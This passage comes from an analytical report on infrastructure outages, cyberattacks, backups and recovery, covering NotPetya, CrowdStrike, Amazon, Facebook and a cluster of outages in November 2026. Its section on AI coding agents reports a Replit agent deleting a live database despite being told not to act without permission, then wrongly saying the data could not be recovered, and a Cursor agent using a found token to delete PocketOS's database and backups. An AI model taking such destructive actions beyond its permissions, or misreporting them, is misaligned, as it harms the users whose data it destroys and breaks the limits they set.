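The losses fell on customers with few alternative suppliers. The ratio of profits to assets fell by 2.9 percentage points for customers with one to four suppliers in the infected company's industry, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. Losses were also larger when the infected company spent heavily on research, which Crosignani and colleagues take as a sign that its products were hard to replace.

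The damage seems to have stopped at the infected companies' direct customers. Crosignani and colleagues found no effect on those customers' own customers. They also found no clear effect on the infected companies' suppliers, perhaps because the suppliers could still deliver their goods or sell them to someone else.

Suppliers will sometimes fare worse than this, because a company that makes a part for one carmaker's vehicles may have no other buyer for it. When a cyberattack stopped production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for weeks in 2025, its suppliers were harmed too, and the British government provided financial support. In Crosignani and colleagues' data, suppliers with few customers did somewhat worse, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

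#### How customers paid their bills

Customers of the companies hit by NotPetya got through the disruption by spending their reserves and borrowing. Many companies have a credit line, which lets them borrow up to an agreed limit whenever they need to. Using confidential records from large American banks, Crosignani and colleagues found that the affected customers increased their borrowing on existing lines by about 4 to 8 percentage points of the limit, while the limits stayed the same. Banks considered these customers riskier and charged them higher interest, but they were as likely as other firms to pay on time.

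As a result, the customers did not have to cut investment or jobs. That matters more to an economy than one bad year of profits, because a company that keeps its staff and equipment can return to normal production as soon as its supplies arrive. However, the companies in the study were mostly large and publicly listed, and the economy was growing at the time. A small business with no credit line could easily have gone bankrupt over the same delay, and it would not have appeared in the data.

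Some relationships with suppliers did not return to normal. Within six months, affected customers had formed 13% to 15% more new relationships with alternative suppliers than the comparison firms had. In 2018 they became more likely to drop the infected supplier. The infected companies suffered a lasting loss, but their customers were probably better prepared for the next attack as a result of the changes.

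### What stops a disruption from spreading

In all these cases, customers had something that kept them going until the supplier recovered. Stocks are the simplest example, and the formula for petrol applies to other goods. If a supplier still delivers 80% of its normal amount, as Maersk roughly did, a customer with five days of stock can last 5 / (1 − 0.8), or 25 days. If deliveries stop completely, the same stock lasts five days. A company that receives parts just before it needs them may have only hours of stock.

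Manual work keeps some deliveries going, which makes stocks last much longer, but it depends on people who know how to do the job without a computer. Maersk had no plan for losing all its IT at once, as Banks admitted, and its staff had to improvise. Workers can run a terminal with pen and paper if people drive the cranes, but more automation makes this harder, and they can do little at a terminal where software drives the cranes.

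Manual work also leaves a backlog of records to enter later. Customs officers could wait four weeks for Maersk's paperwork because they trusted the company and could still inspect everyone else's goods. They might have been less willing to wait if every shipping line had asked them to, since no government can stop checking all its imports for long.

Customers can also switch to another supplier if it has spare capacity. Suppose Maersk carried 15% of the world's containers and lost a fifth of that volume. The other lines could take the missing cargo, 3% of the world total, by carrying about 3.5% more. If the same malware had hit lines that carried 60% of the world's containers, and each lost a fifth of its volume, 12% of the world total would be missing. The unaffected lines would need to carry 30% more, which they almost certainly could not do at short notice.

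In a common-mode failure, many systems fail together because they share a component, supplier or flaw. A customer that uses five shipping lines could lose all of them at once if they run the same vulnerable software, even though it would look safe by the standard of the NotPetya study.

Repairs could also take longer if many companies were hit at once. Maersk needed about 10,000 outside workers and could get them because few companies of its size were competing for them. A hundred victims with similar needs would have required a million. Microsoft's chief executive told Banks that his was not the first such call that day, so Maersk already faced some competition for help. If there were too few engineers, some companies would have to wait, and an outage that would otherwise take two weeks to fix could last for months even if every victim had good backups.

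Credit can cover a longer gap than most inventories can, because a company that can borrow can pay its staff while it has nothing to sell. Credit runs out when the company reaches its borrowing limit or the bank decides the company will never be able to repay. It could also disappear suddenly if an attack disrupted the banks. Banks were affected little enough by NotPetya to keep lending, but Liberty Street Economics points out that the outcome could have been far worse if the malware had left them unable or unwilling to lend. Money also cannot replace a part that nobody can make. A company can outbid other customers for the remaining supply, but one of them will then have to go without.

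## Outages of internet routing, naming and cloud services

When thousands of organisations rely on the same service, a fault in it can stop them all at once. Most of the largest failures of this kind have been accidents. Typically an engineer makes a change that goes wrong, and the operator later publishes a post-mortem, an account of what broke and how staff repaired it. Post-mortems are often more detailed than reports on attacks, because the operator has the logs and its customers want an explanation. However, operators are describing their own mistakes, and usually no outsider checks the account.

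### Routing, naming and control systems

The internet consists of more than 70,000 separately run networks. They find routes to each other through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), in which each network announces to its neighbours which numeric addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. If a network withdraws its announcements, the rest of the internet loses the path to it within minutes, even if all its computers still work.

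The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. A user's computer sends the name to a resolver, a server that the user's internet provider often runs. The resolver queries a root server to find the servers for names ending in .com. The .com servers refer it to the servers that hold the records for example.com, which supply the address. The resolver keeps the answers for a while, so most lookups don't involve the root servers.

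Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out huge numbers of computers and manage them with control programs. These programs start new machines, update addresses and send traffic away from failed machines. Because they control a whole service, a mistake in one can spread faster than staff can react.

### Facebook's missing routes

Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for about six hours on 4 October 2021. Santosh Janardhan, then in charge of the company's infrastructure, explained the next day that an engineer had issued a command during routine maintenance to check the spare capacity of the backbone, the private network that links Facebook's data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone. An auditing tool should have blocked it but had a bug.

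Facebook kept its DNS servers at smaller sites around the world. Engineers had programmed each site to withdraw its BGP routes if it lost contact with the data centres, since that normally meant the site was faulty and users should go elsewhere. When the backbone went down, every site lost contact and withdrew its routes. The DNS servers were still running, but no resolver could reach them to look up facebook.com.

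The engineers then had to go to the data centres in person, because their repair tools needed the same network and DNS that had failed. Getting in took time, and Facebook had designed the equipment to be hard to modify even with physical access. Janardhan thought this security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure.

After Facebook restored its backbone, it could not switch everything on at once. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded the electrical systems. Staff had practised restoring a whole data centre or region, which helped, but had never run a drill for losing the entire backbone.

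### Amazon's empty address record

Amazon's October 2025 outage started with a single DNS record, which held the addresses for the DynamoDB database service in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. Many other Amazon services and outside companies depend on DynamoDB.

According to Amazon's post-mortem, one program regularly produced a new plan for which addresses the record should contain, and three copies of a second program applied the plans, so that the work would continue if one copy failed. On the night of 19 October one copy became unusually slow. It checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it acted, another copy had installed a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote this with its old plan. Meanwhile, the other copy was deleting outdated plans, including the one the slow copy had just installed. This left the record empty, so looking up DynamoDB's name no longer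 returned an address.

Engineers restored the record in less than three hours, but the region needed almost 12 more hours to recover. The system that starts new virtual machines had lost contact with many of its physical servers. When it tried to reconnect to them all, each attempt took so long that it timed out and went back into the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this, and its engineers had to reduce the incoming work and restart parts of the system.

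Attackers can also make domain names unreachable by flooding DNS servers with traffic, without breaking into them. In October 2016, attackers used hijacked cameras and video recorders to flood Dyn, a company that ran DNS for Twitter, Netflix and many other sites. Dyn estimated that up to 100,000 devices took part. The sites' own servers still worked, but many users' devices could not look up their addresses. The flood came in waves, and Dyn had it under control by the end of the day. Sites that also used a second DNS company had some protection.

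### Rogers and the loss of its own telephones

On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million customers of Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, lost mobile, home internet or landline service, some for more than a day. The outage also stopped debit card payments across Canada and kept many people from reaching emergency services.

Xona Partners, a consultancy that Canada's telecommunications regulator hired to investigate the Rogers outage, found that it began in the sixth of seven phases of a network upgrade. Staff removed a filter that limited how many routes reached the core routers. These routers received far more routes than they could handle and crashed. Rogers' mobile and fixed-line services shared the same core, so both failed. Rogers had originally rated the upgrade as high-risk, but its rating software changed the rating to "low" after the earlier phases went well.

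Rogers' staff relied on the failed core to manage the network and on Rogers phones to talk to each other. They could not read the error logs they needed to diagnose the failure, and took about 14 hours to find the cause. Meanwhile, the company had to send its engineers SIM cards from rival operators.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the most privileged part of Windows, where a serious error crashes the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 the company sent customers a file for detecting new kinds of attack. The file called for 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

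Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed in the CrowdStrike outage, less than 1% of all Windows devices. It was a common-mode failure because otherwise unrelated airlines, hospitals and banks all ran the same software. CrowdStrike's customers are mostly large organisations, so the crashed machines caused far more disruption than their share of the total suggests.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but most machines that had already crashed kept crashing before they could download a correction. Someone usually had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, this also required a recovery key, and some companies had stored their keys on servers that had crashed too.

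At 20 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million machines would take about 2.8 million hours, or roughly 35,000 people working eight-hour days for ten days. CrowdStrike said that 97% of the affected software was running again after six days and about 99% after ten. Repairs were this fast because each victim's own IT staff could follow the same published instructions.

Parametrix, an insurance company that models cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines said it lost $500 million and cancelled about 7,000 flights. Parametrix's modeled estimate omits smaller firms and the rest of the world, so the true total was probably higher. It would still have to be many times higher to reach the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

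### Six days in November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft, the US air traffic control network, the largest American bank and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had failures. Many people suspected an attack.

#### Microsoft 365

Microsoft 365 is a package of email, messaging and office services. Most users of its email service could not open their mailboxes from 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026 until 16:10 UTC the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), which summarizes Microsoft's final review. The fault was in the gateway servers, which pass users' requests to the email system. More than 80% of them stopped responding, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026).

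Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in how Windows was set up on these servers. In ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Charles Lamanna, an executive vice-president, says the defect came from a fix and had been present worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble. Under heavy load, too many tasks waited for the same resource and the server froze. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had mostly tested the software on weaker ones.

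Three things then raised the load on the gateways. Microsoft had moved traffic from Teams, its messaging service, onto them about 15 hours earlier. Nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service. Microsoft's report attributes this to planned maintenance, while Lamanna attributes it to an unrelated problem the day before. North American traffic was also at its daily peak. Microsoft says the gateways would have handled this load without the defect.

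Once some servers froze, the system automatically sent their traffic to the others. If a fraction *q* of the servers is out and total traffic stays the same, each remaining server has to carry

1 / (1 − *q*)

times its usual load. With 14% out, that is only 1.16 times the usual load. With half out it is twice, and with 80% out it is five times. Every failure therefore makes the next more likely, and a server that returns to service too early may immediately freeze again.

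Microsoft's engineers had this trouble. Daily Maverick's *Microsoft scrambles as Outlook inbox goes dark* (2026) reports that they first suspected too much demand, then a faulty health check that was removing servers from service. They found no recent change to blame and undo. Microsoft announced that the restored servers were stable, but admitted a couple of hours later that they might fail again once traffic reached them. It had to limit traffic and rebuild some servers with an earlier configuration.

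The outage also affected some companies that had only connected their products to Microsoft's. Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026) reports problems with the tools that link OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI services to Microsoft 365. Features that didn't depend on the email system kept working, and most Teams meetings went ahead. UA.News (2026) reports that, according to the British government, the outage affected public services but critical ones continued.

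#### The grounding of American flights

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern Time on 13 November, radio and radar connections became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights over the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m. (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air all landed safely. Controllers never lost all their radios and radar, and the FAA said it had ordered the stop as a precaution.

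The FAA counted 12,462 cancelled flights that day but said the ground stop had not caused all of them, according to Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained*. IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday* gives an earlier count of 9,132 and cites an estimate by Cirium, an aviation data company, that about 11,000 flights were due to leave American airports after 4 p.m. The FAA's total exceeds Cirium's estimate, so it must include other flights, such as ones that airlines had cancelled earlier in the day.

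Airlines took much longer to recover than the network did, because their planes and crews were in the wrong places. They cancelled more than 4,000 flights on Saturday, according to The Straits Times' *Thousands of US flights cancelled, delayed as air travel system recovers*, and cancelled or delayed more than 11,500 on Sunday. Protos (2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy put the economic cost in the billions of dollars.

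The flood of data began when a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, installed a router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Accounts of the cause still differ. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a fault in the main fibre-optic line kept the router from configuring itself properly. The technician, unaware of this, "forced it through" and set off a flood of messages on a backup line, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. Duffy said L3Harris had configured the router wrongly. L3Harris (2026) said the cause was two types of router that proved incompatible despite years of testing.

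Duffy's department allowed the installation on a busy Friday afternoon because it expected work at El Dorado to have little or no effect on air traffic, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. The FAA had a similar router failure in 2009 and then introduced new safeguards for network changes, but Bedford told Congress he did not think they had been effective, WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reports.

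#### JPMorgan Chase and the NSA

On Monday 16 November, JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing transactions, which it blamed on a software bug. The bank said customers of other banks noticed delays only when they dealt with Chase (The Business Times, *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*). Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports that an FBI official traced the fault to software the bank had released that morning. Transactions were posting normally by the evening.

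The next day the NSA confirmed a problem with its classified internal network. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026), the agency described "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said its most important capabilities were unaffected. It did not explain how routine maintenance had caused the problem.

#### Were these attacks?

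American officials have consistently said that they found no evidence of an attack. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*, reports that security and intelligence officials told a House committee that routine maintenance and patching caused the disruptions. Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused its outage, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft 365 Down Again*.

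Not everyone believed this. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, claimed only "98% certainty", and one Republican senator said that if the outages were a coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world", according to Protos. Social media users had also spread rumours that a global cyberattack would happen on 17 November, the day the NSA had trouble.

How surprising the coincidence is depends on how often large outages happen. Suppose a country has *n* a year at random times, and let λ = 6*n*/365, the average number in six days. Then the number of times a year that one outage is followed by at least two more within six days is, on average,

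*n* × [1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ)].

If large outages happen once a month, one such cluster would be expected about every five years. If there are only four a year, one would be expected about every 120 years. Protos lists several other major American failures in 2026, including an earlier Microsoft outage and one at a railway, so the monthly rate seems more accurate. People also pay more attention to small failures after a big one. Apple's outage on 17 November, which many lists include, prompted reports from only a few thousand of its hundreds of millions of users.

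The explanations are better evidence than this calculation. Microsoft has explained in detail how its outage happened. Duffy has asked for an investigation of L3Harris, so the company would benefit if investigators blamed an attacker, yet it blames its own network's routers. The case for an accident is weaker for JPMorgan Chase, which has said little about its bug, and weakest for the NSA, which would have reasons to keep an intrusion secret. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the organisations that failed or from the government, but there is no positive evidence of an attack on any of them.

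### Why the rest of the internet kept working

None of these failures came close to stopping the whole internet. No company or government runs all of the internet's networks, and each network chooses its own equipment and settings. When Facebook withdrew its routes, other networks kept exchanging traffic. Rogers' customers lost their connections, but customers of rival Canadian operators could still get online.

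The DNS root is hard to take offline, even though there is only one. Twelve organisations run its servers, which share 13 addresses and have copies at well over a thousand sites around the world. BGP usually routes a request to a nearby copy, or to another if that copy fails and withdraws its route. Attackers flooded all 13 addresses for about an hour in October 2002, when there were far fewer copies, and most users noticed nothing. Resolvers also store the addresses of the servers for .com and other endings, typically for up to two days, so they could answer many requests even if every root server went down for a few hours.

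The internet is less diverse than the number of networks suggests. A few companies provide much of the world's cloud computing, and many networks use routers from the same few manufacturers. A flaw in a widely used router could affect otherwise unrelated networks. An outage at one cloud company can also make the internet useless for most people, even if the network itself still works, when the sites and log-in services they need all depend on that company.

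### What a restart would need

Nobody has had to restart the whole internet, so estimates of how long it would take are mostly guesswork. But the outages above show which problems engineers would face.

Electricity would have to be restored first. Large data centres have generators with fuel for perhaps a day or more, but many mobile phone masts have batteries that last only a few hours. Grid operators also need communications to coordinate the restart of power stations after a complete blackout. If they relied on public telephone networks, neither the grid nor the networks could recover without the other, so operators need private links with their own power supply.

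Engineers at different companies would also have to reach each other. Most telephone calls now travel over the same kind of network as internet traffic, and a failure could take down both, as one did at Rogers. Satellite phones, radios and a printed list of numbers would help, but only if companies had distributed them beforehand.

Routing could come back piece by piece. Neighbouring routers normally identify each other by numeric address, so BGP does not need DNS. Two networks with power and an intact cable between them can start exchanging traffic again before the rest of the internet recovers. DNS could follow once the root servers and resolvers were reachable. Root server copies that were cut off could keep using their last set of records for about a week, until those records expired.

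Staff would then need to log in. Many companies keep passwords in an online vault and require a code from a phone app or a central log-in service. If the log-in service is down, the people who could repair it may be locked out. The usual remedy is an emergency account whose password is kept on paper in a safe. After an attack, staff would also have to make sure that the intruder did not have that password.

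Finally, computers use digital certificates to check that they are connected to the right website or server. Certificates expire, and a site normally needs a working internet connection to renew one. Many sites use certificates that last 90 days and renew them after 60. These certificates always have between 30 and 90 days left, so none would expire in an outage of less than 30 days. If renewal dates are evenly spread, half would have expired 60 days into an outage. Some sites now use certificates that last six days, and the industry has agreed to cut the maximum to 47 days by 2029. Shorter lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a stolen certificate, but they leave less time to repair an outage before certificates expire.

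### How far accidents predict attacks

In most of these accidents, engineers corrected the original fault long before everything worked again.

| Outage | Time to find or correct the fault | Time until nearly full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers, 2022 | about 14 hours | about 26 hours |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes | about 10 days |
| Amazon, 2025 | under 3 hours | about 15 hours |
| FAA, 2026 | under 5 hours | about 3 days for flights |

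Correcting the fault would probably take much longer in an attack than after an accident, when staff can usually reverse the last change. Microsoft's outage lasted a day partly because the cause was months old and the engineers had no recent change to reverse. An intruder could deliberately create the same difficulty by planting a fault months ahead or hiding which change did the damage. The intruder might also still be inside the network, able to undo each repair. Staff would have to find every point of access before they could trust their own systems, which is the problem that kept Colonial Pipeline shut.

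Accidents also rarely damage data. CrowdStrike's faulty file left customers' documents untouched, and a technician only had to delete the file to repair a machine. If an attacker had used the same update system to erase disks, each machine would have needed its software reinstalled and its data restored from a backup. At two hours a machine, repairing 8.5 million machines would have taken over 200,000 people ten days, and some data would have been lost permanently. An attacker could also have programmed the update to wait before erasing anything, so that CrowdStrike had no reason to withdraw it after 78 minutes and many more machines received it.

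Accidents may overstate what attackers can do, because the engineers at Facebook and Rogers already had full authority over their networks, and CrowdStrike could send files straight to its customers' machines. An outsider would first have to get that access without being caught, which is difficult but possible, as the hijacking of M.E.Doc's updates in the NotPetya attack showed. Companies have also made some of these accidents harder to repeat. CrowdStrike now sends new files to a small group of machines first. This would limit the damage from a mistake or an obvious attack, but not from an attack that waits until every machine has the file.

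An attacker would also have to break several unrelated services at once, which no accident has done. Each would need a separate attack, since Microsoft's fault could not spread to the FAA's network and would not have worked against Amazon's DNS programs. The November outages overlapped only briefly, so engineers, spare equipment and rival services were available for each. If an attacker had timed the same four failures to happen in the same hour and to recur after each repair, each organisation's staff would have had to work without some of the email, travel and payments they normally depend on.

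## Data that backups can and cannot restore

Most accidental outages leave the data intact, so engineers only have to get the systems running again. After a wiper or ransomware attack, they also need a copy of the data and a safe place to restore it. A few victims have published detailed reports on how they recovered, while surveys of ransomware victims cover far more organisations in much less depth.

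### How restoration works

If ransomware encrypts every server at a company, its staff need a copy of the data made before the intruder altered anything. They also need clean machines, either new ones or old ones they have erased and set up again. If they restore the data to an infected server, the intruder may encrypt it a second time.

The staff next restore the identity system, the directory that people and programs use to log in. Maersk saved weeks because a power cut had kept one copy of its directory offline. If the company encrypts its backups, as security engineers recommend, the staff also need keys stored somewhere other than the locked servers.

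The staff then restart the systems, starting with those that others depend on. For example, an online shop cannot take orders until its stock database works, and the database may need the directory, the internal network and the storage system. Finally, someone has to check that the records are complete and correct and that the intruder has left no way back in.

Many of these steps have to happen one after another, so a company with perfect backups can still be closed for months. A company that only checks that last night's copy exists has tested only the first step.

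### Copies that were missing or within reach

A battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon on 26 September 2025 affected 647 systems and destroyed 96 of them, according to Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire*. The cause was physical, but an intruder who controlled the same storage could have erased the same files.

The worst loss was G-Drive, where 125,000 officials kept their work. It held 858 terabytes, and the government concluded that the files would be difficult to recover because nobody had made a backup (The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*). Tom's Hardware reports that an unnamed source told the press G-Drive was too large to back up. This is a poor excuse, because the first copy would take about eight days (858 × 8,000 / 10 seconds) over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection,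 which is ordinary for a data centre. Later backups would need to include only changed files.

An anonymous Reddit post by bil-sabab (2025) says that officials searched for the lost files on their own computers, in emails and on paper, and that one ministry had required its staff to keep documents only on G-Drive. The post is a weak source, and its figure of 750,000 users is six times the usual one. But if it is right about the rule, the ministry that followed the policy most strictly had the fewest copies elsewhere.

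TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* says 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had backups, and The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* says none had disaster recovery. Both can be true, because disaster recovery usually means a second set of servers ready to take over, while a backup is only a copy of the data. The Asia Business Daily also questions the official claim that staff backed up over 60% of the centre's systems daily.

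Tom's Hardware reported that only 17.8% of the services were running again eight days after the fire. The fire had destroyed 15% of the affected systems, so lost data cannot explain most of the delay.

Customers who rent space in a data centre may not know whether a second copy of their data exists. After a data centre fire in Delhi in June 2026, the head of Matrix Cellular, which sells SIM cards to travellers, said his company had potentially lost more than 20 years of data. "If there is a backup it should have been restored by now," he said 20 days later, according to Reuters' *Tata Delhi data centre fire sparks data loss fears; Google Cloud disrupted*.

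#### CloudNordic

CloudNordic, a Danish hosting company, lost its primary and secondary backups in a ransomware attack. The attack struck on 18 August 2023 while the company was moving servers between data centres, and some of the machines were already infected before the move, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hosting provider CloudNordic loses customer data in ransomware attack* (2023). According to the company's statement, which LowEndBox reproduces, the intruders reached the administration systems and used them to encrypt whole disks, including both sets of backups.

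CloudNordic refused to pay. It told customers that it could not re-create any more data and that most of them had lost everything they kept with it (TechTarget). Danish media reported that hundreds of companies were affected, and the director did not expect to have any customers left, according to Data Center Dynamics. As at Beget three years later, the intruders could reach the backups from the same systems that staff used to manage everything else.

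#### UniSuper

In 2024 a blank setting did almost the same damage to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. Google's staff had left one parameter empty when they created a private cloud for UniSuper in early 2023. The software assumed a one-year term and deleted the private cloud when the term ended. It sent no warning because it only warned customers about deletions they had requested (Google Cloud, *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers*, 2024).

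UniSuper (2024) said it had kept duplicates in "two geographies" and that the deletion removed both. Google describes these as two zones within one region, so the duplicates may have been closer together than UniSuper's statement suggests. The outage began on 3 May, and Capital Brief reported that UniSuper told members they could log in again from midday the following Thursday.

UniSuper credited backups held by a second provider for its recovery, and people often describe the case that way. Google's later account says that backups in a different Google service, in the same region, also survived and were "instrumental" in the recovery. Those backups survived because the deletion did not extend to that service, not because they were stored far away.

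Some simple probability shows why a shared control system is so dangerous. Suppose each of two copies has a chance *p* of being lost in a year, independently of the other, and there is also a chance *c* that a single command destroys both. The chance of losing everything is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*².

If *p* is 1% and *c* is zero, the chance of losing both copies is 1 in 10,000. If *c* is 0.2%, the chance rises to about 1 in 480. A third copy under the same control would hardly reduce this risk, but a copy that the command cannot reach would. This is why security engineers recommend offline or immutable backups, and why some American banks keep protected copies of their account records in separate vaults.

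### Good copies with nowhere to restore them

Unlike CloudNordic, the British Library, the United Kingdom's national library, still had its collections after a ransomware attack on 28 October 2023, but it lost the computers it needed to use them.

The Rhysida gang encrypted some of the British Library's servers and destroyed others, partly to hinder recovery and partly to hide its tracks. The Library's report, *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024), calls this destruction the most damaging part of the attack. The Library believed it had safe copies of its digital collections and the catalogue data describing them, but did not confirm until December 2023 that it had usable backups. It then had to build new servers and check each set of data before restoring it.

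Much of the old software could not be restored, because the manufacturers no longer supported some programs and others would not run on the more secure servers the Library was installing. The losses included the main library system, which handled everything from cataloguing to interlibrary loans. The Library blamed the length of the recovery mainly on its reliance on old systems.

The gang also destroyed so much evidence that investigators could identify only a likely point of entry. As at Colonial Pipeline, this uncertainty made it harder to know which systems were safe. The Library's monitoring system had blocked suspicious activity two days before the attack, but staff investigated, found nothing obviously malicious, reset the password and unblocked the account.

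The Library got a searchable catalogue back online in January 2024 and planned to finish its permanent replacements within 18 months, but the work took longer. In July 2025 a government minister told Parliament that a range of online services were still disrupted (Parallel Parliament's *British Library*). In November 2025 the Library was still rebuilding its infrastructure "from the bottom up", according to British Library's *Restoring our services* (2025). In February 2026 its interim chief executive said that readers would regain access to all its electronic publications in March (Digital Humanities Now's *British Library boss*, 2026).

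The buildings stayed open throughout, and exhibitions drew more visitors than planned. Email, finance and payroll kept working because the Library rented them as cloud services, separate from its own servers. Researchers suffered most. They could not use parts of the collection for two years, and they will not get that time back even if the Library eventually restores full access.

### What surveys of victims show

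The British Library was unusually slow to recover, judging by Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026). Sophos, a security company, paid the research firm Vanson Bourne to interview 2,158 IT and security managers at organisations that had suffered a ransomware attack in the past year. The criminals encrypted data in 56% of the attacks. Among those victims, 66% used backups to recover, 48% paid the ransom and got data back, and only 2% got nothing back. The figures add up to more than 100% because some victims both used backups and paid.

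These results are weaker evidence about wipers than they seem. Since 34% of the victims did not use backups but only 2% recovered nothing, about a third recovered data some other way, mostly by paying. Many of them would have lost the data if the attackers had been unable or unwilling to supply a key. Some may have had good backups and paid because it seemed faster, so a third is more of an upper limit than an estimate of the share who would have lost data without a key.

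The survey's recovery times include the 44% of organisations whose data the attackers never encrypted. Sophos reports that 55% of all the organisations recovered fully within a week and 97% within three months. If every organisation whose data was not encrypted recovered within a week, then only about one in five of those with encrypted data did (11 of the remaining 56 percentage points). The true share is probably higher, but the report does not give it.

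The 2026 report has no figure for how often attackers reach backups. In a 2024 Sophos survey, 94% of victims said that attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and 57% of those attempts succeeded. Attackers therefore reached the backups of slightly more than half of all victims. Yet 68% of victims with encrypted data that year restored from backups. The two groups are not identical, but the figures suggest that many victims lost some backups and kept others.

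Sophos sells protection against ransomware, and several of the report's recommendations are for the kinds of products and services it offers, so it benefits if ransomware looks both common and manageable. Many respondents also have reasons to be optimistic, since they are judging recoveries they were responsible for. The survey covers only organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, and it probably misses companies that closed after an attack.

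Results for a single country can change sharply from year to year. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026* (2026), the share of British victims who used backups doubled in a year, from 39% to 78%, while the share who paid and got data back fell from 54% to 18%. With an average of about 70 affected organisations per country in 2026, the margin of error for one country would be roughly 10 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a 39-point rise. Either British companies changed their habits unusually fast or the survey reached a different mix of companies.

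Even a perfect survey would cover only separate attacks by criminals who wanted their victims to be able to pay. It couldn't show how many victims would recover if a wiper hit thousands of organisations in the same week.

### Live databases deleted by AI agents

AI coding agents have also deleted live data without an attack. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit when it erased his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. He had told it not to change anything without permission. The agent then said the deletion could not be undone, but Lemkin recovered the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones.

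The best-documented case of 2026 involved PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates it to 24 April. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single command. The backups were on the same storage volume as the database, and the newest copy elsewhere was three months old.

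PocketOS rented the volume from Railway, a cloud provider. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, explains that the agent found a long-lived access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file. It used the token to send Railway a command to delete the volume. Railway gave people 48 hours to cancel a deletion they made on its website, but it didn't apply that delay when a program sent the command directly.

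The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Meanwhile, the rental firms pieced their bookings together from payment records, calendars and emails, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. Railway first indicated that it could not recover anything, but by 27 April it had restored the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, 2026). It also extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs (Railway, *Changelog #0288*, 2026).

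PocketOS recovered its data because Railway had kept a disaster copy that the customer did not know about and the agent could not delete. This copy would not have helped with every kind of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a post on Railway's help forum, another customer asked for the same rescue after someone had erased tables inside a database. According to the reply, Railway takes a snapshot when a customer deletes a whole volume, but this customer's volume still existed, so Railway's systems treated the database as working normally but empty.

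Neither agent was trying to cause damage or needed any hacking skill. The PocketOS agent could delete the company's data because someone had left a powerful token where the agent could read it. An agent that intended to destroy the data would have had good reason to look for Railway's copies too, but it would have had to break into Railway itself to reach them. That is much harder than using a token it had found.

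### Records that someone has quietly altered

Altered records are harder to notice than an encrypted or empty database, so every clean backup may be deleted before anyone finds the changes. Public reports of intruders altering business records for months are scarce, so the following example is hypothetical. A wholesaler keeps a database of what its customers owe and stores each daily backup for 90 days. An intruder starts changing balances on day 0, and an accountant notices on day 120. The oldest backup dates from day 30, so every remaining backup contains false balances.

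In general, suppose the company copies its data every *T* days and needs *D* days to notice a change. The last clean copy could be up to *T* days older than the first false entry. To be sure of still having it, the company has to keep its copies for at least

*D* + *T* days.

For the wholesaler, that means 121 days with daily copies and 150 days with monthly ones. None of the three schedules Railway offers would be enough.

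| Schedule | How long Railway keeps each copy | Oldest possible copy on day 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 days | day 114 |
| Weekly | 27 days | day 93 |
| Monthly | 89 days | day 31 |

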